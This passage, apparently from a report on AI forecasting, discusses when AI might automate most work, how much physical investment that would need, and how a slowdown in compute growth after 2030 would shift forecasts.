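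A median of 2040 fits the view, suggested by Erdil's earlier work, that automation also needs a great deal of physical investment. *AI in 2030* cites a 2025 economic model by Erdil and colleagues in which a large enough training run could automate all work, and the optimal investment in AI quickly rises to more than a tenth of world output. Even after such a training run, companies would need enough chips to do the work of whole industries, and robots or other machines for physical jobs.

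A slowdown in computing growth around 2030 would greatly change forecasts for milestones not reached by then. If spending levelled off and computing per dollar kept rising 1.49× a year, a fixed budget would buy about 54 times as much computing in 2040 as in 2030. At the recent 5× annual growth in training compute, the same increase takes two and a half years.
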